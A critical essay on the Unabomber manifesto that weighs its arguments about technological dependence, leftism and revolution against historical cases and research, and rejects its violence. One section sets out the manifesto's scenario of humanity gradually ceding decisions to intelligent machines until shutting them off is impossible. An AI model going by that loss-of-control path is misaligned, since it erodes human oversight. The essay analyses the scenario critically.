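The manifesto's main example is the car (paragraph 127). At first nobody had to own one, and those who did could travel faster and farther, while people on foot lost nothing. Then cars became numerous. Drivers needed licenses, insurance and traffic laws, and pedestrians had to wait at lights. Cities spread out until most people could no longer walk to work or to the shops, so they had to drive or take public transport, although nobody had decided to make people depend on cars.

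FC thinks people find this hard to resist because each advance is good on its own. In Note 21, FC uses a chess analogy to explain how many good things can add up to a bad one. A grandmaster who looks over a player's shoulder and suggests one good move does him a favor, but if he suggests every move, he spoils the game. The analogy works because people play chess for the sake of playing. But someone whose child is ill wants the child to recover, and would happily let a doctor make every decision. So the chess analogy persuades only readers who already accept that people need the effort as well as the result.

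Reversal is difficult because people, and then whole economies, come to depend on an innovation and can give it up only for something more advanced (paragraph 129). Opponents also have to fight many threats at once, including surveillance, propaganda and genetic engineering (paragraph 130). Kaczynski argues that they tire because they work only to prevent something bad, while scientists work for a reward they enjoy, and that most defenders of freedom relax after a victory (paragraph 132). He treats it as well known that people work better for a reward than to avoid a bad outcome. Psychologists have often found that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, which suggests the opposite.

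The car example holds up well, and similar examples are easy to find. But people's dependence on cars varies a good deal. The Dutch make more than a quarter of their trips by bicycle, partly because campaigners in the 1970s got cities to rebuild their streets. FC could fairly reply that cyclists also obey traffic lights, but he is still wrong to suggest that the pressure is always towards more dependence on technology.

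### Changing people to fit

Kaczynski argues that human nature used to limit what societies could demand. People who were pushed too far rebelled, fell ill or stopped working properly, and their society broke down or lost out to a more efficient one (paragraph 143). He fears that technology will remove this limit by changing people. His first example is antidepressants, which he says let people tolerate conditions they would otherwise find intolerable (paragraph 145). He also discusses surveillance cameras, propaganda, entertainment, a possible gene therapy for criminal tendencies, and Sylvan Learning Centers, which coach children to enjoy studying.

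Kaczynski expects technological control over people to grow through well-meant decisions rather than a plot. A psychiatrist who prescribes an antidepressant is doing the patient a favor, and parents send a child to a Sylvan Learning Center because otherwise he may not find a job (paragraph 152). Kaczynski sees the danger in the cumulative effect, which paragraph 156 illustrates with an imaginary treatment for stress. Many people take it, so society can put more pressure on everyone, so more people need it. In a passage that the Post's text omits, he extends this to the point where few people can survive without the treatment.

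This could happen wherever people compete. If most students took a drug that helped them study, the rest would fall behind. But FC's evidence that it has already happened is weak. He thinks the system could not have put so much pressure on people without mass entertainment, but he doesn't show that the pressure rose because people were watching television. He also assumes that a treatment serves the system whenever it helps someone cope, so he can count almost any successful therapy as a form of control.

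### Ellul's "technique" and the later theory of competition

FC classes a tutoring company as technology because he follows Jacques Ellul, whose book *The Technological Society* appeared in French in 1954. Ellul used "technique" to mean every method that people have rationally worked out for the sake of efficiency, in any field, including advertising, management and teaching as well as machines. Kaczynski later wrote that he had intended the manifesto for people who would never get through Ellul's difficult book. He also stated Ellul's principle more carefully than he had in the manifesto, writing that people can decide what to do with a particular technology at a particular time but can't control the overall development of technology or its long-term effects.

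The manifesto doesn't really explain why a society can't control its own development. Kaczynski (2020) tried to supply the reason in *Anti-Tech Revolution*, first published in 2016. As Moen summarizes its first chapter in *The Unabomber's Ethics*, small events can have huge effects, so no society can predict its own behavior for long, and control requires prediction. But people often control things they can't predict far ahead, as a driver does by watching the road and correcting.

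The second chapter is about competition among self-propagating systems. The reviewer John Jacobi quotes its definition of such a system as one that "tends to promote its own survival and propagation", such as a living organism. In *Why the Technological System Will Destroy Itself*, a 2011 version of the chapter, Kaczynski argues that natural selection works on all these systems. Those with the traits that best suit them to survive and spread tend to do so. He calls this "an obvious tautology" and says that the propositions he builds on it are plausible but that he can't prove them. According to Moen, he uses energy as an example. Groups that burn fossil fuels will outcompete groups that limit themselves to renewables, which also leave more fuel for their rivals. Kaczynski concludes that the environmental movement will never succeed.

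The manifesto's argument from competition is better than its principles of history because it gives a reason why the trend continues. Anyone who gives up a useful technology alone risks losing to someone who keeps it. But competitors can sometimes agree on rules and punish those who break them, and a cleaner technology can become the cheaper one, as solar power now has in much of the world.

### Four cases

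In 1995 FC wrote that nobody knew what would result from ozone depletion (paragraph 169). Governments had already signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every country in the world later joined. The UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022 found that they had phased out almost 99 percent of the chemicals the treaty controls, and projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over the Antarctic. The negotiators amended the treaty repeatedly as the evidence came in, without having predicted all this in advance.

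The ozone treaty counts against FC's claim that societies rarely or never solve major problems by a rational plan (paragraph 137). But FC grants in paragraph 139 that people may one day settle environmental problems by such a plan, because doing so is in the system's long-term interest, and says that preserving freedom or the autonomy of small groups never is. The treaty fits that distinction, since manufacturers found substitutes and people kept their refrigerators, but small groups gained no control over their own affairs. The distinction doesn't protect Kaczynski's later theory, which says that competition prevents such long-term restraint. The treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made staying out a disadvantage.

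Paragraph 139 also makes the argument hard to test, because FC can always say that a successful reform served the system. A fairer test would be a useful technology that people gave up without having to, and heritable genome editing comes close. FC was sure that no technological society would ban all genetic engineering of human beings, and that no code that only limited it would last (paragraph 124). FC was right that there would be no total ban. In late 2023, Britain and the United States approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease, which alters the patient's blood cells but is not passed on to children. But when Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed the policies of 106 countries in 2020, they found 75 that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none that expressly allowed it. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies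 in 2018, a court sent him to prison for three years.

Kaczynski would answer that the technology is still there, "waiting" (paragraph 133), and that it will be introduced as a way to treat the sick. American companies already sell genetic tests for choosing among embryos, and in 2025 investors funded start-ups that want to edit embryos. He may turn out to be right. But he sets no date by which the bans must fail, so they could hold for any number of years without proving him wrong.

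Germany got about 30 percent of its electricity from nuclear power in 2000 and closed its last three reactors in April 2023. Italy had closed its own by 1990. So a country can give up a major technology that it depends on, including one that FC names as a threat to people's security. The German campaign lasted almost half a century after farmers and winegrowers occupied a building site at Wyhl in 1975, much longer than FC expects people to keep up such an effort. FC would answer that Germans replaced one source of power with others, which he allows for in paragraph 129, and that they depend on the electricity grid as much as ever. He could add that Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025. The German case refutes the claim that nobody can remove a bad part of modern technology, but it doesn't show that anyone can shrink the technological system as a whole.

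The Amish come closest to the freedom Kaczynski describes. Each congregation, usually a few dozen families, decides which devices its members may use. Many forbid owning a car but allow rides in other people's, and some keep the telephone in a shared shed outside the house. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College counted about 178,000 Amish in 2000 and more than 400,000 in 2024. In note 7, the manifesto calls them "a partial exception" because they are passive and inward-looking and have little effect on anyone else. It says that the system would be in serious trouble if too many people belonged to tightly knit groups.

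Kaczynski describes the Amish fairly, but admitting that they are an exception weakens his argument more than he suggests. For over a century they have refused the car, his main example of a technology that nobody can refuse. They can do this because they decide as a group, so no family has to hold out alone. They also depend on the tolerance of the majority, including a 1972 Supreme Court ruling that let them take their children out of school after the eighth grade. They have not slowed technology down for anyone else.

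### Intelligent machines

Paragraphs 171–178 apply the argument to a future in which machines can do everything better than people. Kaczynski suggests that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, until society became too complicated for people to run and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide" (paragraph 173). The machines would not have seized power, and people would not have knowingly handed it over. Alternatively, a small elite might keep control. It would no longer need anyone else's labor, so it could kill the rest of humanity, let them die out, or keep them like domestic animals, looked after and busy with harmless hobbies (paragraph 174). If computer scientists fail to build such machines, he expects growing unemployment among the less able and growing demands for training and obedience on everyone else (paragraph 175). In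 the first scenario, people come to depend on machines for decisions as they came to depend on cars for journeys. This could happen through a long series of sensible choices, without malice, which is probably why people who detested Kaczynski took the scenario seriously.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, read the passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), where the inventor Ray Kurzweil quotes it. In a 2000 article for Wired, which the publisher of *Technological Slavery* quotes, Joy wrote that he could easily have been the Unabomber's next target but "saw some merit in the reasoning". He used to show friends the quotation and watch their reaction when they learned who wrote it. Joy wanted scientists to give up certain dangerous lines of research, which is the sort of reform that FC considers hopeless. Interest has grown with the technology. Sagar's *Ted Kaczynski's deadly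 rationalism* (2026) reports that after the AI model Claude solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, one of Kaczynski's letters spread online because it had predicted that AI would end human-centered mathematics. Sagar, who does not admire Kaczynski, warns that something has gone badly wrong with a worldview only a few premises away from the Unabomber's. His warning is a good reason to check the premises, but it doesn't show which of them is false.

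### The deadline

Kaczynski gave one forecast a time frame, writing that the system would probably either gain enough control over people to survive or break down within 40 to 100 years (paragraph 162). Counting from 1995, that means between 2035 and 2095. He wrote that the system was in a desperate struggle with problems that threatened its survival, chiefly problems of human behavior.

The period covered by Kaczynski's forecast hasn't begun, but some of the problems he lists in paragraph 150 have already eased. Between 1995 and 2023, the violent crime rate in the United States fell by almost half and the teenage birth rate by more than three quarters, without gene therapy. Kaczynski could credit prisons, cameras and sex education, all of which he counts as methods of control. His forecast will have failed if industrial society still exists in 2095 and nobody has had to re-engineer people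 to keep it running.

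## The case against the left and for revolution

Kaczynski argues that reform is hopeless, so the system has to be brought down. He wants to keep "leftists" out of any movement against technology, and about a fifth of the manifesto's paragraphs attack them.

### What FC means by leftism

FC uses "leftism" for a psychological type that he says is common among socialists, feminists and campaigners for gay, disability and animal rights, though not everyone in these movements fits it (paragraph 7). He claims that leftists suffer from "feelings of inferiority", which include low self-esteem, powerlessness, defeatism and guilt (paragraph 10). He infers these feelings from activists' behavior. In his account, they take offense at words for minorities, identify with groups that seem weak or defeated, and dislike competition because they feel like losers (paragraphs 11–16).

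Kaczynski argues that an influential part of the left, mostly intellectuals and upper-middle-class people, is also oversocialized, meaning that even a forbidden thought makes them feel guilty (paragraphs 25–27). They want to rebel but can't reject society's basic values, so they choose a value that society already professes, such as racial equality or peace, and accuse society of betraying it (paragraph 28). For example, supporters of affirmative action say they want to preserve African American culture, but he thinks they really want black people to become executives and scientists, which is what the system requires of everyone (paragraph 29).

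Al-Gharbi (2023) quotes Kaczynski as saying that people who campaign against racism or sexism are no more rebels than people who campaign against corruption. Al-Gharbi adds that multinational corporations and nearly all leading cultural institutions have embraced these causes. But a cause can be right even if it is useful to employers. The system may also need these values less than Kaczynski thought, since many large American companies cut their diversity programs in 2025 after the government turned against such programs.

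FC regards leftist activism as a surrogate activity, so it concludes that no victory will satisfy leftists. When they win equal opportunities they demand equal results, and if society granted every demand they would find new ones within a couple of years (paragraphs 219–220). In FC's view, leftists also feel strong only as members of a mass movement. They want to unite the world, which requires fast transport, modern communications and psychological techniques, so they will never permanently give up technology (paragraph 214). FC therefore rules out all collaboration with leftists, and fears that they would flock to a rebellious movement and take it over (paragraph 213, where the Post's text evidently misprints "attracted" as "unattracted").

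### Hidden motives

FC concedes that many leftists, possibly most, are decent and tolerant people, and says that he is describing the movement, not each member (paragraph 223). He calls the vagueness of the word "leftist" a serious weakness and admits that he would often struggle to classify a particular person (paragraph 227). He also allows that he may be wrong to treat leftism as a modern symptom of the disrupted power process (paragraph 232). If he is, the chapters on leftism lose most of their connection to his case against technology.

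The main problem with Kaczynski's case against the left is that he claims to know what leftists secretly feel, and no behavior could prove him wrong. He takes angry protest as a sign of hostility, and lying down in front of vehicles as a sign of masochism (paragraph 20). Even quiet, polite people may be what he calls "crypto-leftists", who he says could be the most dangerous leftists of all (paragraph 230).

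In paragraph 21, Kaczynski argues that activists can't really want to help black people, because their hostile demands alienate white people. But people often choose bad tactics for goals they sincerely hold. The same reasoning would show that Kaczynski didn't really want to end industrial society, since his bombs repelled people he might have persuaded. Even the anarchist John Zerzan, one of his staunchest defenders, objected that the bombs could easily kill children and mail carriers.

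Kaczynski's own cause may also be a surrogate activity. He expects revolutionaries to work harder than reformers because fulfilling their vision is a powerful reward (paragraph 141), which is very close to what he says about leftists. He could reply that he already lived off the land and still felt deprived of freedom, so his goal passes the test. But a feminist could say that she would feel deprived of equality in a cabin too. In a 1985 journal entry that Fleming quotes, Kaczynski wrote that anyone who takes great risks over social issues has "some powerful personal motive". If so, having such a motive can't be a special fault of the left.

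FC has better historical evidence, since Robespierre, the Bolsheviks and the Spanish Communists did turn on their allies (paragraph 217). But they led small, committed groups that claimed to act for everyone, and FC also wants a small, committed group to lead his revolution. In *The Unabomber And The Future Of Industrial Society*, an essay for the anarchist paper Fifth Estate, Fulano (1996) compares FC to the worst kind of secretive, authoritarian leftist group and objects that FC's definition of leftism covers almost any act of solidarity with people outside one's own circle.

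### Surveys of the left

Psychologists long doubted that left-wing authoritarianism was common enough in Western democracies to be worth studying. In *Clarifying the Structure and Nature of Left-Wing Authoritarianism* (2022), Thomas Costello and colleagues developed a questionnaire for it using six samples totaling 7,258 participants. The questionnaire measures hostility to people at the top of society, support for censorship, and contempt for traditional values. High scorers reported more negative emotion than right-wing authoritarians and were more likely than low scorers to say they had taken part in political violence.

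This supports FC's claim that some leftists are coercive and unhappy. But Costello and colleagues found that left-wing and right-wing authoritarians share many traits, and that the left-wing ones were less dogmatic. FC treats these traits as typical of the left in particular. The questionnaire also identifies authoritarians within the left, so it doesn't show what most feminists or socialists are like.

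Ann Krispenz and Alex Bertrams (2023), in *Understanding Left-Wing Authoritarianism*, came closer to FC's claim about motives. They surveyed two American samples of just under 400 people each. Support for violently overthrowing the social order correlated with an antagonistic form of narcissism in one sample and with psychopathic traits in the other, but not with altruism or commitment to social justice in either. They suggest that some activists use politics to satisfy their own needs. They measured this support by asking people whether they would replace the established order by any means necessary, so the finding applies to revolutionaries like Kaczynski at least as well as to the campaigners he despised.

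Research on well-being gives Kaczynski partial support. Barry Schlenker and colleagues (2012), in *Conservatives Are Happier Than Liberals, but Why?*, found that American conservatives reported more personal control, optimism and self-worth than liberals. But Sean Wojcik and colleagues (2015) looked at behavior instead of self-reports and found that liberal politicians smiled more intensely in photographs and used more positive language than conservative ones. In Finland, Oskari Lahtinen (2024) found that people with strong "critical social justice" attitudes were more anxious and depressed, though these attitudes were no more closely linked to distress than being on the left in general. These correlations can't show whether low self-esteem leads people to the left, worrying about injustice makes people unhappy, or something else causes both.

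### The revolution

Kaczynski argues that revolution can be easier than reform because few people will devote their lives to restricting genetic engineering, but many might make sacrifices for a whole new world (paragraph 141). He says that only a minority has to be committed, as in the French and Russian Revolutions, if it is large and active enough to dominate (paragraph 142). He thinks industrial society's own problems have to weaken it before this minority could bring it down. Until then, he wants revolutionaries to add to the strain and spread an ideology opposed to technology (paragraphs 166–167).

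The revolution is not aimed at governments, and Kaczynski advises against taking office early because voters would remove a green party that shrank the economy (paragraph 194). He wants the revolution to be worldwide, since dictatorships that kept their technology might otherwise dominate countries that gave theirs up. He accepts the risk that dictators will run the system anyway, because he thinks that would be only slightly worse than a democratic industrial society (paragraph 195).

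Kaczynski insists above all that destroying the industrial system must be the revolutionaries' only goal (paragraphs 200 and 206). If they also wanted social justice, he argues, they would need central organization to enforce it, and that would require transport, communications and most of the rest of modern technology (paragraph 201).

FC's two precedents don't help his case much. He says that the French and Russian revolutionaries destroyed the old society but failed to build the one they wanted (paragraph 182). But both revolutions produced a stronger central state, and the Soviet Union industrialized very quickly. He also chose two revolutions that took power. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow governments, end occupations or secede, all easier goals than ending industry everywhere. About a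 quarter of the violent campaigns succeeded, compared with just over half of the nonviolent ones, which usually attracted more people.

In the Fifth Estate essay, Fulano shares Kaczynski's hatred of industrialism but thinks that only majorities can bring about the change Kaczynski wants. He expects that an attempt to cause a collapse would drive frightened people to the state for protection, and recommends building alternative institutions and communities. Current Affairs' *The Tragedy of the Unabomber* (2023) admires some of Kaczynski's criticisms of technology but similarly argues that his contempt for the left and his unwillingness to join a movement led him to methods that could not have worked. These critics are more persuasive about his strategy than about their own, because no majority for dismantling industry exists and Kaczynski had good reason to doubt that one would form while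 people were comfortable.

### Wild nature

FC thinks an ideology must be for something as well as against something, and he proposes wild nature as the ideal. He includes in this the parts of the living world that humans do not manage and the parts of human nature that organized society does not regulate (paragraph 183). He says one advantage of this ideal is that nobody has to design a utopia, because nature takes care of itself. After industry, people would have to live as peasants, herders, fishermen or hunters, and he expects that local communities would generally have more autonomy (paragraph 184). But peasants in pre-industrial states often owed rent, labor or obedience to a lord, so this gain in autonomy is uncertain.

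Some critics thought Kaczynski had added nature to the manifesto to win supporters. They could point to a journal entry in which he mocks "nature-worshipers" and admits to poaching and littering in logged-over woods. Fleming thinks the ideal was sincere, and that Kaczynski cared more about wildness than untouched scenery. In a 2004 letter, Kaczynski wrote that he preferred abandoned wasteland to a national park because there he could hunt, build a shelter and light a fire without supervision.

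Fleming concludes that Kaczynski was an anti-technology terrorist, not an environmentalist. Radical environmentalists tend to see nature as a cooperative balance and life as sacred, which discourages them from killing. Kaczynski saw nature as a violent struggle and used that view to justify his own violence. He also wrote an essay urging Earth First!, a radical environmental group, to focus more on genetic engineering, computers and propaganda. The clearest evidence is that he would still have wanted to destroy the system if it had solved its environmental problems, because the system would still be managing nature.

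The classification matters because people have used Kaczynski as the main example of environmentalist murder. Fleming cites a study of 11,562 illegal incidents linked to the environmental and animal rights movements between 1973 and 2010. Only four were fatal, and Kaczynski carried out three of them. Fleming's reading relies partly on defining environmentalism as a central concern with nonhuman nature, but the archive supports his reading well. He still thinks it likely that some environmentalists will eventually kill.

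### Would a collapse last?

FC rejects the common belief that technology never goes backwards. It distinguishes small-scale technology, which a village can maintain unaided, from organization-dependent technology, which works only while a large society supports it (paragraph 208). When the Roman Empire fell, village craftsmen could still build water wheels, but aqueducts fell into disrepair and Europeans forgot Roman methods of road building and sanitation. A refrigerator is even more vulnerable, because local craftsmen would need factory-made parts, a suitable gas, a generator and a great deal of copper wire (paragraph 209). FC thinks that if people lost such technology for a generation, rebuilding it would take centuries, because they would need tools to make the tools to make the tools (paragraph 210).

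He is right that complex technology can disappear, though the Roman case supports this less clearly than he suggests. Popes repaired some of Rome's aqueducts in the early Middle Ages, and Constantinople, where the imperial state survived, kept its own in use for centuries. Village crafts can disappear too. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins writes that people in Britain stopped making pottery on the wheel for almost 300 years after Roman rule ended. That makes technological regression more plausible, but it also means survivors couldn't count on the simple skills FC expects them to live by.

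It is much less clear that industry would stay away. Survivors would already know what was possible, which the first industrial societies had to discover, and they would have scrap metal and books to work from. FC wants factories destroyed and technical books burned because he sees this danger (paragraph 166). He says there is no reason to think anyone would want to rebuild industry (paragraph 210), but also warns that many people would be anxious to restart the factories soon after the collapse (paragraph 165). On his later theory of competition, the first region to recover steelworks and engines would have a large advantage over its neighbors.

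He could answer that people have already used up the most accessible coal and oil, so a second industrial revolution would be harder than the first. That is reasonable, but it suggests industrial society's return would be delayed, not permanently prevented. He himself grants that it may return, and leaves the problem to whoever is alive in 500 or 1,000 years (paragraph 212).

### The moral case

Kaczynski concedes that if the system broke down suddenly, many people would die, because the world can't feed itself without advanced technology. Even a gradual breakdown would probably involve much suffering (paragraph 167). The death toll would be enormous, since synthetic fertilizer alone supports the food supply of roughly half the world's population. He offers three defenses of revolution despite this.

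Kaczynski first argues that revolutionaries can break the system only if it is already likely to collapse, and that a later collapse would be worse, so they may reduce the number of deaths. This could be true, but only if collapse is very likely without a revolution. Suppose a collapse would kill the same share of people whenever it came. The world now has about 8.3 billion people, and the UN's 2024 projections have the population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Causing a collapse now would reduce expected deaths only if a collapse at the peak were otherwise more than 80 percent likely. Kaczynski could reply that growing dependence on technology would raise the share killed, which would lower the threshold. But he claims only "a good chance" of collapse, and elsewhere he says the system may survive.

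His second defense is that many people value freedom and dignity more than a long life, and that dying for a cause may be better than living without purpose (paragraph 168). People can reasonably make that choice for themselves, but the revolution would make it for billions of others, including children. Most people would have no say in it, even though FC complains that individuals have only a tiny share in large decisions.

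Finally, Kaczynski says it is not certain that the system's survival would cause less suffering than its breakdown (paragraph 169). He lists the system's harms, including shattered cultures, psychological distress, environmental damage and dangerous weapons. He also fears that genetically engineered crops would let the population grow indefinitely (paragraph 170), but birth rates have fallen so far that the UN now expects the population to peak. The other harms are serious, but uncertainty about future suffering is a weak reason to cause a disaster that he expects to kill many people.

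These defenses are about collapse, and none of them shows how murdering the owner of a computer rental store would bring one closer or make it less deadly.

### Moen on the premises

In *The Unabomber's Ethics*, the philosopher Ole Martin Moen argues that Kaczynski reaches his conclusion through ethical premises that he never defends.

1. Technology's harms count, but its benefits hardly do. Moen points out that average life expectancy has more than doubled since the late eighteenth century. He overstates this slightly, because FC does mention longer lives in paragraph 1, but FC gives them almost no weight afterwards.
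2. A harm is much worse when technology causes it than when nature does. Kaczynski worries about power plants that might fail but not about rain that might fail, and about oppression by bureaucracies but not by tribes.
3. Without a return to pre-industrial life, humanity faces either extermination or a life like that of domestic animals. Moen says Kaczynski gives no argument for ruling out better futures. FC does describe several scenarios and says there could be others (paragraph 177), but he can't imagine a good one.
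4. Those futures are so bad that any cost is worth paying to avoid them. Moen compares this to escaping from a concentration camp, where an attempt makes sense even if it will probably fail.

The fourth premise explains why Kaczynski could recommend a revolution without showing that it would work. Moen thinks a serious attempt would require revolutionaries to destroy advanced libraries and computers worldwide, and to imprison, brainwash or execute everyone with an advanced scientific education. Kaczynski would then have to trust the revolutionaries to give up that much power, even though he warned that power-hungry people take over movements.

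Moen prefers the proposals of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Julian Savulescu, who share some of Kaczynski's fears about technology. They recommend research on threats to human survival, stronger institutions and international cooperation. Savulescu also defends more surveillance and, if feasible, the use of biological means to make people more cooperative. Even readers who reject the manifesto can find that last proposal worrying, because Kaczynski predicted that people would be changed to suit technology.

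### Accepting the argument without the violence

David Skrbina, a philosopher who corresponded with Kaczynski for almost a decade, is his most sympathetic academic reader. In *A Revolutionary for Our Times* (2010), Skrbina argues that technology determines or shapes everything people do in daily life. A lecture outline of this essay, *David Skrbina, Introduction to Kaczynski’s Technological Slavery*, explains that Skrbina takes a murderer's ideas seriously because attacking a person does not refute his argument. Moen notes that Skrbina does not endorse Kaczynski's calls for violence.

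Skrbina is right to separate the argument from Kaczynski himself, but the rest of the doctrine isn't peaceful even if one rejects the bombings. FC grants only a remote possibility that industry could disappear gradually and painlessly through a change in attitudes (note 32). Anyone who wants the industrial system to end has to explain how billions of people would eat without it.

Some sympathetic writers compare Kaczynski's violence with that of governments. In *On the Question of Technological Slavery*, Skrbina (2015) begins "a quick study in comparative morality" with an American military helicopter over Afghanistan, and Fulano contrasts Kaczynski's three killings with the deaths in the 1991 Gulf War. The comparison is a good reason to judge governments by the same standard, but it doesn't excuse Kaczynski. Fulano calls most of the victims "little more than bystanders" but is too easy on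 Kaczynski in saying that readers need neither condemn nor condone him.

### Rationalism and later admirers

Sagar calls Kaczynski's thinking a "deadly rationalism" and links it to a hubristic, inhuman kind of science. He compares Kaczynski with Luigi Mangione, whom he identifies as the killer of the health insurance executive Brian Thompson in December 2024. Both men excelled at technical subjects, came to see people as badly adapted to modern technology, and thought violence was a fitting response. Sagar grants that technical talent doesn't inevitably lead to murder, and two cases would not be enough to show that it did.

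Kaczynski argues step by step for a revolution that would kill a vast number of people, and he never treats that conclusion as a reason to doubt the steps. Yet he admits in paragraph 231 that he has relied heavily on intuition and that some of his statements may be "flatly false". Someone who believed this should have been far less willing to kill for the argument.

Mangione posted a review of Kaczynski's ideas in January 2024. According to Sagar, Mangione criticized Kaczynski in his journals for killing indiscriminately but not for killing itself. Sagar doubts that anyone will ever know how much Kaczynski directly influenced Mangione. Some ecofascists, who combine environmentalism with racial nationalism, have adopted Kaczynski as an icon, though in a 2020 essay he condemned them as "fixated on race".
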